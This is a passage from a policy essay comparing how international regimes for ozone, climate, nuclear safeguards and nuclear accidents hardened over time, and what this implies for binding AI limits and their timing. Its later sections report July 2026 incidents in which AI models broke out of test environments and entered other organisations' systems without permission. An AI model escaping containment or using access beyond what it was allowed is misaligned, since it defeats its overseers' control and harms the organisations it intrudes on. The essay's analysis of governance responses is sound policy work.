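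Incident reports are another source of evidence, because the victims of an AI system's failure can report it even if the developer does not. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain incident databases. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested to Stokel-Walker that countries could realistically cooperate on detecting incidents and sharing information about them. But a record of past failures would be of little help in assessing an unreleased model with abilities that no earlier model had.

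Governments can demand evidence from companies that an orchestrator can only request. American and Chinese companies build almost all the leading general-purpose models, so their two governments could give a joint scientific group most of the evidence it needs by requiring their own developers to cooperate.

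## How institutions grow from general agreements to binding limits

A joint scientific group on AI might remain an advisory body, or it might become the first part of a regime with binding limits. Several older regimes started with similarly modest arrangements. One common route begins with a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and creates permanent institutions. Governments then add protocols, which are treaties under the convention that set specific limits. European countries used this route to limit sulphur pollution, and governments used it to set strict limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In climate policy, governments adopted binding limits but later went back to voluntary ones.

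### How a weak body gains powers

The staff of a new body can make the next agreement easier to reach, even though they can't overrule a government. A secretariat drafts texts, collects reports and reminds governments of deadlines. Regular meetings give supporters of stricter rules an occasion to propose them. Reports provide a baseline, since a treaty can hardly require a country to halve its use of a chemical if nobody knows how much it uses. Each government also needs officials to write its reports, and over the years these officials become experts who know their foreign counterparts.

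A much larger step is to let a majority tighten the rules for everyone. Normally a new treaty limit binds only the states that ratify it, so a reluctant state can stay out. If members agree in advance to be bound by majority votes, a reluctant state must accept the stricter limit or leave. Governments may find such a rule easiest to accept at the beginning, when the limits are loose.

De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2013), in *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*, describe a kind of governance based on continual revision and open participation. They distinguish it from comprehensive treaties and from the looser networks that include orchestration. It suits a new technology because the founders don't need to know the right rule at the start.

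But an institution can grow without having much effect. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, adopted in 2003, has a secretariat and a conference that meets every two years. McHardy (2021) reports in *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* that the conference has issued guidelines, confirmed that the convention covers heated tobacco products, and adopted a protocol against smuggling that came into force in 2018. McHardy considers the convention a success.

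Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, tested the treaty's effect on smoking with data from 71 countries that account for over 95 percent of the world's cigarette consumption. Smoking had been falling worldwide since about 1985, and they found no sign that it fell faster after the treaty was adopted in 2003. In rich and European countries, adults smoked on average over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the researchers' model predicted. In poorer and Asian countries, they smoked over 500 more. The measures the treaty recommends do reduce smoking where governments carry them out fully, so the difficulty seems to be getting governments to do so. However, the researchers could not observe what would have happened without the treaty, and smoking might have fallen more slowly.

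### How a weak body can block a stronger one

A weak body can also weaken the demand for a stronger one. A government under pressure to act can point to its membership as proof that it is acting. Diplomats and campaigners have limited time, and they may spend it preparing for the existing body's meetings. The body's staff may resist a new organisation that would take over their work. States that like the weak rules can insist that every proposal go through the existing forum, where they have a veto.

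This effect is hard to prove, because nobody can observe the stronger body that might have existed instead. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a plausible case, since governments have discussed verification there for decades without agreeing to any. But the same governments might have refused inspections in any forum. A warning sign is that a body's members keep meeting and reporting but never tighten a rule, even as the danger grows.

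### The ozone treaties

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments began discussing the problem in 1981 and adopted *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* in March 1985. They promised to cooperate on research, monitoring and information exchange "in accordance with the means at their disposal". The convention did not limit CFCs, but it created a secretariat, a regular conference and a procedure for adopting protocols. The governments also asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to organise talks on a CFC protocol, to be adopted in 1987 if possible.

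Two months later, British scientists reported that a hole opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their use of halons, a related group of chemicals, from 1992. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) describes the 50 percent cut as a compromise between an American proposal for 95 percent and a European one for a freeze.

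The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* allows members to tighten existing limits without a new treaty. Expert panels review the evidence, and the secretariat circulates any proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it. Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change if it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The new limit binds every member six months after official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. In practice, members have made these changes by consensus, but a lone objector has less power because the others could outvote it.

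Within five years members had replaced the original cut with a complete phase-out:

| Meeting | Limit on CFC use in richer countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50 percent by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25 percent by 1994, zero by 1996 |

This procedure applies only to chemicals already on the list. To add a new one, members must amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. Countries that refuse face trade restrictions. From 1990 members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. A country that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for trade in that chemical. An outsider that can prove it meets the limits may still trade, so the ban pressures countries to meet the limits as well as to join.

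Poorer countries received more time and money. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay their cuts by ten years. In 1990 members created a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the costs of compliance. It started with $240 million and had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. If a developing country can't meet its limits because the promised help was inadequate, it can notify the secretariat, and members must consider its case before they start proceedings against it.

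The protocol's non-compliance procedure relies on a committee of ten governments. Any member can report itself or another member, and the secretariat can also raise a case. The committee usually begins by offering help and agreeing on a timetable, but members can later suspend a country's privileges under the treaty, including trade. In 1995 Russia said it could not stop making CFCs on time. Other members accepted a delay but restricted Russia's exports, and donors paid to close the factories. Russia stopped production in 2000. The case supports both the managerial school, which favours help, and its critics, who stress penalties.

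According to Sunstein, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 95 percent. Every country has ratified both treaties. The ozone layer is expected to recover by around the middle of the century, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018).

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors, and members report their own figures, but scientists can check the total by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened its controls, and emissions fell again.

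### Why the ozone limits worked

One explanation is that the limits cost very little. Before the American government committed itself, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the protocol would mean for the United States, in 1985 dollars. Sunstein reports the results:

| | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| All members make the cuts | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The United States makes them alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

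Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancers up to 2165, so the figures depended on a very long forecast. By these estimates, the United States would gain about 65 times the cost even if no other country acted, and a government that believed this would have no temptation to cheat. Industry's prospects had also improved by 1986, as American companies made progress with safe substitutes.

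Charles Sabel and David Victor reject part of this account in Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?*. They argue that the protocol worked because its members learned by solving one problem at a time. In each sector, such as solvents, foams or refrigerants, committees of experts from industry, universities and government looked for substitutes. If a search failed, members could grant an exemption or extend a deadline. For asthma inhalers, a committee consulted doctors and manufacturers country by country. Once companies had invented safe alternatives, the committee warned the industry that a ban on the old inhalers was coming.

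In *Fixing the Climate* (2023), an interview by Filippo Barbera, Sabel says that experts in the late 1980s expected to find substitutes for only about half of the harmful products. He also stresses the threat that drove the search, which he calls a penalty default, meaning a rule so unattractive that companies would rather help the regulator find a better one. After DuPont, a leading producer, called for a phase-out, other companies risked losing their markets if they didn't follow.

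In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) gives more weight to trade. He explains that a threat to stop trading with outsiders is credible only if members would want to carry it out. Members of the Montreal Protocol would have wanted to, because CFC production could otherwise have moved to countries without limits. They never had to, because the threat was enough to bring those countries into the treaty.

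The cases of India and China support Barrett's argument. India planned to expand CFC production and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. It signed in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and members were offering to pay for its phase-out, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Sabel himself says that China had recently invested in CFC factories, and that the decisive argument for joining was that it could not otherwise export refrigerators to rich countries. Both countries joined after the fund was created, so their decisions can't show how much trade would have mattered without the money.

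These explanations mostly apply to different parts of the history. Low expected costs best explain why the United States pushed for limits in 1987. The committees help explain why members could tighten the limits so quickly, and trade and money explain why reluctant countries joined. Barrett also accepts that conditions were unusually favourable, partly because the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements.

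Governments could try to copy the ozone treaty's trade ban by selling advanced AI chips only to countries that accept a limit. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so the threat to withhold them has lost some of its force. Offering to relax those restrictions in return for a verified limit would be closer to what India and China received under that treaty.

### How climate limits became softer

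Governments followed the same sequence for climate change, starting with a framework convention in 1992. Almost every country joined, and Barrett describes compliance as perfect, because the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. After a 1988 conference in Toronto, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each set a voluntary target of cutting emissions by 20 percent by 2005, and none of them met it.

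The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding limits. Industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries had no limits, and Russia and other former communist countries received limits well above their emissions at the time. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The US Senate had unanimously opposed any agreement that harmed the American economy or left out developing countries. Sunstein notes that the mandatory cuts would have cost the United States more than any other country.

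Kyoto's penalty was weak because the violator had to impose it on itself. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it also had to agree to its limit for that period, so it could demand one that was 130 tonnes higher. Barrett contrasts this with a dispute over American steel tariffs at the World Trade Organization, where the injured party imposes the penalty. In 2003 the European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on goods such as Florida oranges, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

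Canada had promised to reduce its emissions to 6 percent below 1990 levels, but in 2005 they were 25 percent above. In December 2011 it announced that it would leave the protocol. Its environment minister said this would save about 14 billion Canadian dollars that Canada would otherwise have had to spend on emission credits from other countries. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the period its target covered, and Canada paid no penalty.

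The countries that stayed did much better. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period complied, and that only nine needed credits from abroad. But the former communist countries met their targets largely because their industries collapsed in the 1990s. Downs and colleagues would see this as another case of high compliance with shallow rules.

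An amendment to the Kyoto Protocol set a second round of limits for 2013 to 2020. Japan and Russia refused to take new targets, and so few countries ratified the amendment that it came into force only on the last day of the period.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced Kyoto's approach. Every country must submit a plan to limit its emissions and update it every five years, but each chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

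The Paris Agreement gave up binding targets but gained much wider participation. It is hard to say how much this has achieved. Sabel and Victor noted in 2020 that global emissions had risen by two-thirds since 1990. UNEP estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with forecasts of 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement. Cheaper solar and wind power explain much of the improvement. Subsidies and industrial policy in Germany, China and elsewhere did much to lower those prices, and much of that support began before Paris.

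Sabel and Victor blame the design of the climate treaties. They argue that the negotiators copied the ozone treaties' legal form but left out the committees that searched for solutions in each industry. The climate conference also decides by consensus, so its least ambitious members can hold back the rest. Battistoni's reply, *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation*, questions their use of the ozone case and asks why its lessons had not advanced climate policy in three decades. Part of the answer is surely that fossil fuels are far more important to most economies than CFCs were. Frontier AI is probably closer to fossil fuels in this respect, because governments and companies expect much of their future growth to come from it.

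### What voluntary climate initiatives delivered

Climate policy has also been a large trial of orchestration. Since 2014 the UN and the governments that host its climate conferences have encouraged cities, companies and investors to make their own pledges and work together in voluntary initiatives. Kalfagianni and Young found that few of the 147 articles they reviewed covered such participants. The research they cite suggests that orchestration can inspire greater ambition and that orchestrators should support small local experiments as well as large projects.

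Many initiatives lacked the features needed to judge their effect. In 2017, Katharina and Axel Michaelowa checked 109 of them for an emissions target, incentives to meet it, a baseline, and a procedure for monitoring and verifying results. About half had none of these, and fewer than 15 percent had at least three.

Banks were among the most promising intermediaries, since they could refuse to finance polluting companies. In 2021 the UN convened the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) found that banks with climate commitments did not cut lending to the sectors they had targeted for decarbonisation any more than banks without commitments did, and did no more to finance renewable energy.

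The alliance also lost members under political pressure. The six largest American banks left around the time President Trump returned to office, after Republican politicians had attacked such alliances. The alliance closed in October 2025. The UN could not make the banks stay, and no regulator punished them for leaving, whereas banks that ignore the money-laundering lists risk heavy penalties at home.

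### How nuclear inspectors gained access

The IAEA's inspection powers grew over four decades, mostly after governments found the old ones inadequate. Its first inspection rules, adopted in 1961, covered only small reactors. Members extended them to larger reactors and other plants during the 1960s. Inspectors still checked only the facilities or materials that a state had placed under safeguards, often because a foreign supplier required it, so a state could legally build a second plant without inspections.

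The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and required members without nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all of their nuclear material. In practice, inspectors mainly checked that the material a state had declared was still where it should be, and they had little chance of finding undeclared material.

Iraq exploited this weakness. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the declared fuel at its Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings there and at other sites. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to the whole country, and they uncovered a large effort to enrich uranium that the safeguards had completely failed to detect in time.

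The IAEA's board responded first by using powers it already had. In 1992 it confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites. The following year the agency requested such a visit in North Korea, after samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, but the request gave the board grounds to report it to the Security Council.

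The board then approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, related research and the manufacture of some equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples to look for traces of secret work. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force, but each state decides whether to accept one, so inspectors have the weakest rights in some of the countries under the most suspicion.

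Iran is the clearest example. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspections then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped complying. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors the next month.

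Defenders of soft AI governance can fairly cite the IAEA, which grew from modest beginnings. When governments wanted stricter inspections after 1991, the agency already had trained inspectors, laboratories and a board that could act. But the countries that pushed hardest for its growth did not have to give up their nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrains countries without them, whereas an AI limit would have to bind the leading powers.

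### When soft rules press reluctant states

In most of these cases a binding treaty came early, even if it required little. *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) compares how non-binding and binding institutions worked alongside each other in efforts to protect the North Sea, reduce cross-border air pollution and restrict fishing subsidies.

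Skjærseth and colleagues found that governments adopt ambitious goals more easily in soft institutions. They think flexibility about who takes part and which sectors are covered matters more than the usual explanations, which are that such goals don't need ratification and that governments worry less about the cost of compliance. This flexibility lets a few willing countries set a strict goal without waiting for the rest.

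Efforts to reduce North Sea pollution show how governments can move from a general goal to binding rules. In 1987, environment ministers from the surrounding countries set a goal of roughly halving the amounts of nutrients and dangerous substances that reached the sea. Their declaration was not legally binding, but in the early 1990s many of the same governments adopted binding European rules on sewage and farm pollution and a new convention on the north-east Atlantic. *North Sea Pollution Control* (2012) treats the ministers' conferences, the convention and the European Union as three partly overlapping institutions.

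According to Skjærseth and colleagues, an ambitious soft regime puts pressure on reluctant states when they negotiate binding rules, but this depends on strong public interest in the problem and reasonable agreement on the risks and possible solutions. Alkan Olsson's *What Role for Soft Law* reaches a similar conclusion about climate rules and adds that the outcome also depends on the bargaining power of the states that favour hard or soft law. For AI, public concern has grown, but experts and governments still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how to respond. The United States, which has more bargaining power than almost any other country, rejects global rules.

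Skjærseth and colleagues also found that binding rules were more likely to change behaviour if negotiators had not weakened the targets. Governments prepare more carefully for legally binding commitments. But part of the advantage came from close review and verification, which states can also build into soft institutions, as they did for military inspections in the Stockholm Document.

A weakly enforced agreement can seem effective when a better-enforced one caused the improvement. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions*, a later statistical study, examined a UN protocol on air pollution that lacked strong enforcement. Emissions had fallen in the countries that joined it, but the study attributes the fall to a European Union directive that covered many of the same countries. It suggests that the directive worked because the Union could enforce its rules.

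Binding limits on fishing subsidies took much longer. Members of the World Trade Organization began negotiating them in 2001, and the first agreement came into force in September 2025. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing depleted stocks, but members have not yet agreed on limits to the broader subsidies that encourage overfishing.

### The conditions for hardening

The ozone and nuclear regimes became stricter under conditions that were mostly missing for climate change:

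| Condition | Ozone | Nuclear safeguards | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading states wanted the limit | Yes; the United States expected to gain even alone | Yes; their own weapons were exempt | The United States rejected Kyoto |
| States had an acceptable alternative | Substitutes arrived as the limits tightened | Civilian nuclear help, and protection by allies for some | Clean energy was expensive until the 2010s |
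| Others could withhold something valuable | Trade and money | Nuclear supplies and sanctions relief | Very little |
| Outsiders could check compliance | Yes, by measuring the air | Poorly before 1991, better afterwards | Fairly well, from fuel statistics |
| A majority could tighten the rules | Yes, for listed chemicals | Partly; states could refuse the new protocol | No; the conference needed consensus |
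| An alarming discovery created urgency | The Antarctic ozone hole | Iraq's hidden programme | Mostly gradual warnings |

The comparison of the three cases suggests that shared science and regular meetings are not enough. Climate change has had a large scientific panel since 1988 and annual conferences since 1995, and governments can estimate one another's emissions fairly well, but they lacked a way to make cutting emissions more attractive than staying out of an agreement. Three cases cannot prove which conditions are necessary, and it is easy to recognise such conditions once the outcome is known.

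In AI, an orchestrator could improve measurement and set up regular meetings. It could also prepare proposals for governments to adopt if an accident changed their minds, as the IAEA's staff did after 1991. It would have much less influence over whether Washington and Beijing want a limit, or whether either can offer the other enough to win its agreement. A voting rule would be especially hard to obtain, because neither is likely to let a majority of other countries decide how much AI it may build. A more realistic rule might require both to agree to any tighter limit, but then either could keep the limits weak for as long as it liked.

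## Whether binding rules can arrive in time

Most of the regimes that became stricter did so slowly. Critics of soft AI governance fear that a developer could lose control of its systems, or a country could gain a lead that nobody can undo, long before a similar process produced a binding limit. In five earlier cases, governments took from two and a half years to more than half a century to get from a weak first arrangement to a binding limit or stronger inspections, and in one of them they are still waiting:

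| Subject | First step | Stricter rule | Interval | When the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Framework convention, March 1985 | Limits on CFCs, September 1987 | 2½ years | January 1989 |
| Military exercises in Europe | Voluntary notices, August 1975 | Inspections that hosts could not refuse, September 1986 | 11 years | January 1987 |
| Nuclear tests | Group of seismic experts, July 1976 | Test ban treaty, September 1996 | 20 years | Not yet in force |
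| Nuclear safeguards | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, March 1970 | Model Additional Protocol, May 1997 | 27 years | Separately in each state that accepts it |
| Biological weapons | Ban without inspectors, April 1972 | None | 54 years so far | Never |

If biological weapons count as the longest case, the median interval is twenty years. The true record is probably worse, because these cases are not a random sample. Four of the five led to a stricter rule, which is partly why people remember them, while soft initiatives that led nowhere are easier to forget.

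The starting dates are also debatable. Governments began discussing the ozone layer in 1981, which would make that interval more than six years. Seismic experts from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1958, which was 38 years before the test ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was binding from the start, so its 27 years are the time governments took to strengthen inspections rather than to turn a soft commitment into law.

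If we count from the Bletchley summit of November 2023, governments have already gone longer without a binding rule on AI than they did on ozone. They would have a rule in late 2034 at the pace of the European inspections, and in 2043 at the pace of the test ban.

Whether that is too late depends on how quickly the danger grows. Suppose that each year carries a chance h of an AI disaster, or a decisive lead, that no later rule could undo. A rule that takes L years then has a chance of (1 − h)ᴸ of arriving in time:

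| Time to a binding rule (L) | h = 5% a year | h = 10% | h = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2½ years | 88% | 77% | 57% |
| 11 years | 57% | 31% | 9% |
| 20 years | 36% | 12% | 1% |
| 27 years | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |

Nobody has measured h, and it would probably change as models improve, but the calculation shows how much depends on speed. If governments moved as fast as they did on the ozone treaties, starting with soft measures would be a reasonable bet even at fairly high levels of risk. At the speed of the test ban, this approach would usually fail even if the risk were only 5 percent a year.

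### The pace of AI as a deadline

New data from OpenAI suggest that AI progress has sped up. In November 2026, the company published how well 13 of its base models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, predict a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. It measured this by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is the average of −log p over the small pieces of text in the sample, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. Better predictions give a lower figure.

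Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, talks as quick as those on ozone would give models time to improve as much as they would have in almost eighteen years at the old rate.

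That comparison probably exaggerates the change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Over that period OpenAI made most of its progress in later stages of training, which the measure doesn't capture. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Progress in AI as a whole was therefore not slow during the years that look slow in OpenAI's data.

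The recent jump may also be temporary. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, progress should slow once the company has caught up. The sample of code is also small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, although he doubts it.

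Other evidence for acceleration doesn't depend on OpenAI's data. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of it in three of four measures of capability, and attributed them to reasoning models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. This creates a second deadline, because a limit on capability is useless if the tests it relies on stop working before governments adopt it.

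Timelines forecast inside the companies are shorter than almost any of the historical intervals. Lorica reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Both men work for companies that benefit when their technology looks powerful, so their views are not independent evidence.

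OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, and less than four years later, by July 2026, its models had broken into another company's systems. Europe took eleven years to get from notices of military exercises to inspections.

The UN's timetable is slow by this standard. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) limits the Global Dialogue on AI to two days a year. Governments can next review the terms of the Dialogue and the scientific panel in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Before then, the chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments on priorities for AI governance. If the review led straight to negotiations as fast as the ozone talks, governments would agree on a limit in spring 2030.

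### What made the Chernobyl convention so fast

Governments can move much faster after a shock. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until after instruments in Sweden detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted a convention that requires states to give early notice of nuclear accidents. It came into force on 27 October.

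The IAEA's *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in nuclear safety and radiological protection* (1986) records that the agency's board decided on 21 May to call a meeting of government experts. Experts from 62 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in Vienna on 21 July. By 15 August they had agreed by consensus on the notification convention and another on emergency assistance.

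Under the notification convention, a state responsible for an accident that may send dangerous radiation across a border must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and exactly where. It must then supply details such as the likely cause, the amount of radioactive material and the weather. Every member must also name a contact point that is available at all times.

The drafters had four weeks, but they could draw on earlier work. Szasz's introduction to *Conventions on Nuclear Accidents* (1986) notes that the IAEA had developed two sets of guidelines in 1983 and 1984. One dealt with emergency assistance, and the other with which events states should report and what information they should exchange when a release crosses a border. The two conventions cover the same subjects. Counted from the guidelines, the interval was between two and three years, about the same as for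 ozone.

The guidelines made a quick agreement possible, but governments did not reach one until the accident gave them a reason to. An accident may lead to less when governments have no draft to work from. They adopted no such convention after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, although that accident also alarmed other countries much less because it sent no dangerous radiation abroad.

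Negotiators also made it easy for the convention to enter into force, requiring the consent of only three states and a thirty-day wait. The nuclear test ban needs the consent of 44 named countries, which is why it is still not in force after thirty years. An AI treaty could also start with a few members, but it would do little about the race until both the United States and China had joined.

Above all, the convention required very little. States promised to report accidents that their neighbours would probably detect anyway. They did not accept inspectors or penalties, and any state could opt out of the procedures for settling disputes. The convention does not require states to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear powers voluntarily declared that they would apply it to all their nuclear activities.

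More demanding rules took longer, even after an event that changed what governments wanted or would accept:

| Event | Rule that followed | Time | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notice of nuclear accidents, September 1986 | 5 months | Guidelines on what to report |
| Gorbachev takes power, March 1985 | Inspections of military exercises, September 1986 | 18 months | Notices of exercises, and talks under way |
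| Discovery of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Limits on CFCs, September 1987 | 28 months | The framework convention |
| Discovery of Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | Model Additional Protocol, May 1997 | About 6 years | Inspectors and a board able to act |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety, June 1994 | 8 years | IAEA safety standards |

After the Chernobyl accident, states agreed on a notification treaty in five months but took eight years to agree on a general treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants. Even that treaty relies on national reports and peer review, not international inspectors.

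Governments had preparatory work to build on in all five cases, so the comparison can't show how much time that work saved. It does suggest that soft governance should aim to shorten the last stage, between governments wanting a rule and having one.

### Whether the 2026 break-ins were a similar shock

AI had a possible Chernobyl moment in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's four cases, the models reached the internet from the tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

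Politicians reacted quickly to the Hugging Face incident, but by early December Congress had passed no law limiting the most advanced AI. On 22 July, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the incident had led to renewed calls for regulation. The next day, members of the House of Representatives proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents held on 30 September.

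The measures that did take effect were voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early August the White House had finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, including for unintended hacking, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors check the controls. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

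The closest international parallel to the Chernobyl convention is the incident channel the United States and China agreed on in September. Days earlier, Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, judged that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. The nuclear convention specified which accidents states had to report, but the threshold for an AI alert was still unclear in mid-November, according to EconoTimes.

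The incidents similarly helped to make notification an urgent subject, but more than four months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, no government has accepted a binding international duty to report such events. The experts in Vienna, by contrast, had finished their draft in less than four months.

One likely reason is that the break-ins did much less visible harm. Radioactive fallout gave even countries without reactors a strong interest in early warnings, while the AI incidents mainly affected companies and other organisations. Diplomats also had no agreed guidelines on which AI incidents to report, so they had less to turn into a treaty.

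An orchestrator could write those guidelines before the next incident. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts on informal diplomacy for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*. They concluded that near-term cooperation is most feasible on incident reporting, shared categories of risk and help for countries with less expertise. Rivals could do all three without revealing sensitive details or giving anyone access to their computers. Such guidelines would prepare governments much better for a notification treaty than for a limit on compute, which would also require trained inspectors and tested instruments.

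### Does soft governance cost time?

Critics could cite the White House accord as a case of soft governance delaying hard law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the accord made self-regulation Washington's formal response to the worst series of AI safety failures so far. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as largely settling the matter. Legislators who want a binding law now have to explain why the voluntary accord isn't enough, while the public may already be losing interest in the incidents.

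Defenders can reply that no binding deal was on offer. Trump opposed new safety rules before the accord, so he would probably have resisted a law even without the accord. The accord also says that governments may eventually want to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". Ebner and colleagues likewise see informal diplomacy as a bridge to binding rules, not a substitute for them.

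The accord may already have encouraged some openness. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman linking OpenAI's release of its perplexity data to the companies' promise to set shared standards. Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's figures. Governments would need such data to write a limit on pace. But both companies were already under pressure to slow down, so they might have published the figures anyway.

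The absence of a binding law can't settle this dispute, because both sides would expect it. Several other kinds of evidence would be more informative:

- **Support before and after.** If a bill had been gaining supporters and lost them after the accord, this would suggest delay. If it never had enough votes, the accord probably cost little time.
- **The reasons opponents give.** A legislator who drops a bill and cites the accord is better evidence of delay than one who always opposed regulation.
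- **Reuse.** If a later law adopts the accord's audits or the companies' measurements, the voluntary stage probably saved some drafting time.
- **Review dates.** Governments that see a soft body as a first step should want a fixed date for strengthening it, while those that want to avoid binding rules should prefer to leave the date open.

The UN's AI bodies offer some evidence of the last kind. In an earlier draft (United Nations, 2025), the panel and the Dialogue "shall be reviewed" in the Assembly's 82nd session. In the final text, the Assembly says only that their continuation "may be considered and decided upon" then. The change makes the review easier to avoid, though it doesn't prove that anyone wanted delay, since negotiators often weaken a text to get consensus. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that a review could give the bodies "more teeth", so the weaker wording helps any government that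 prefers them weak.

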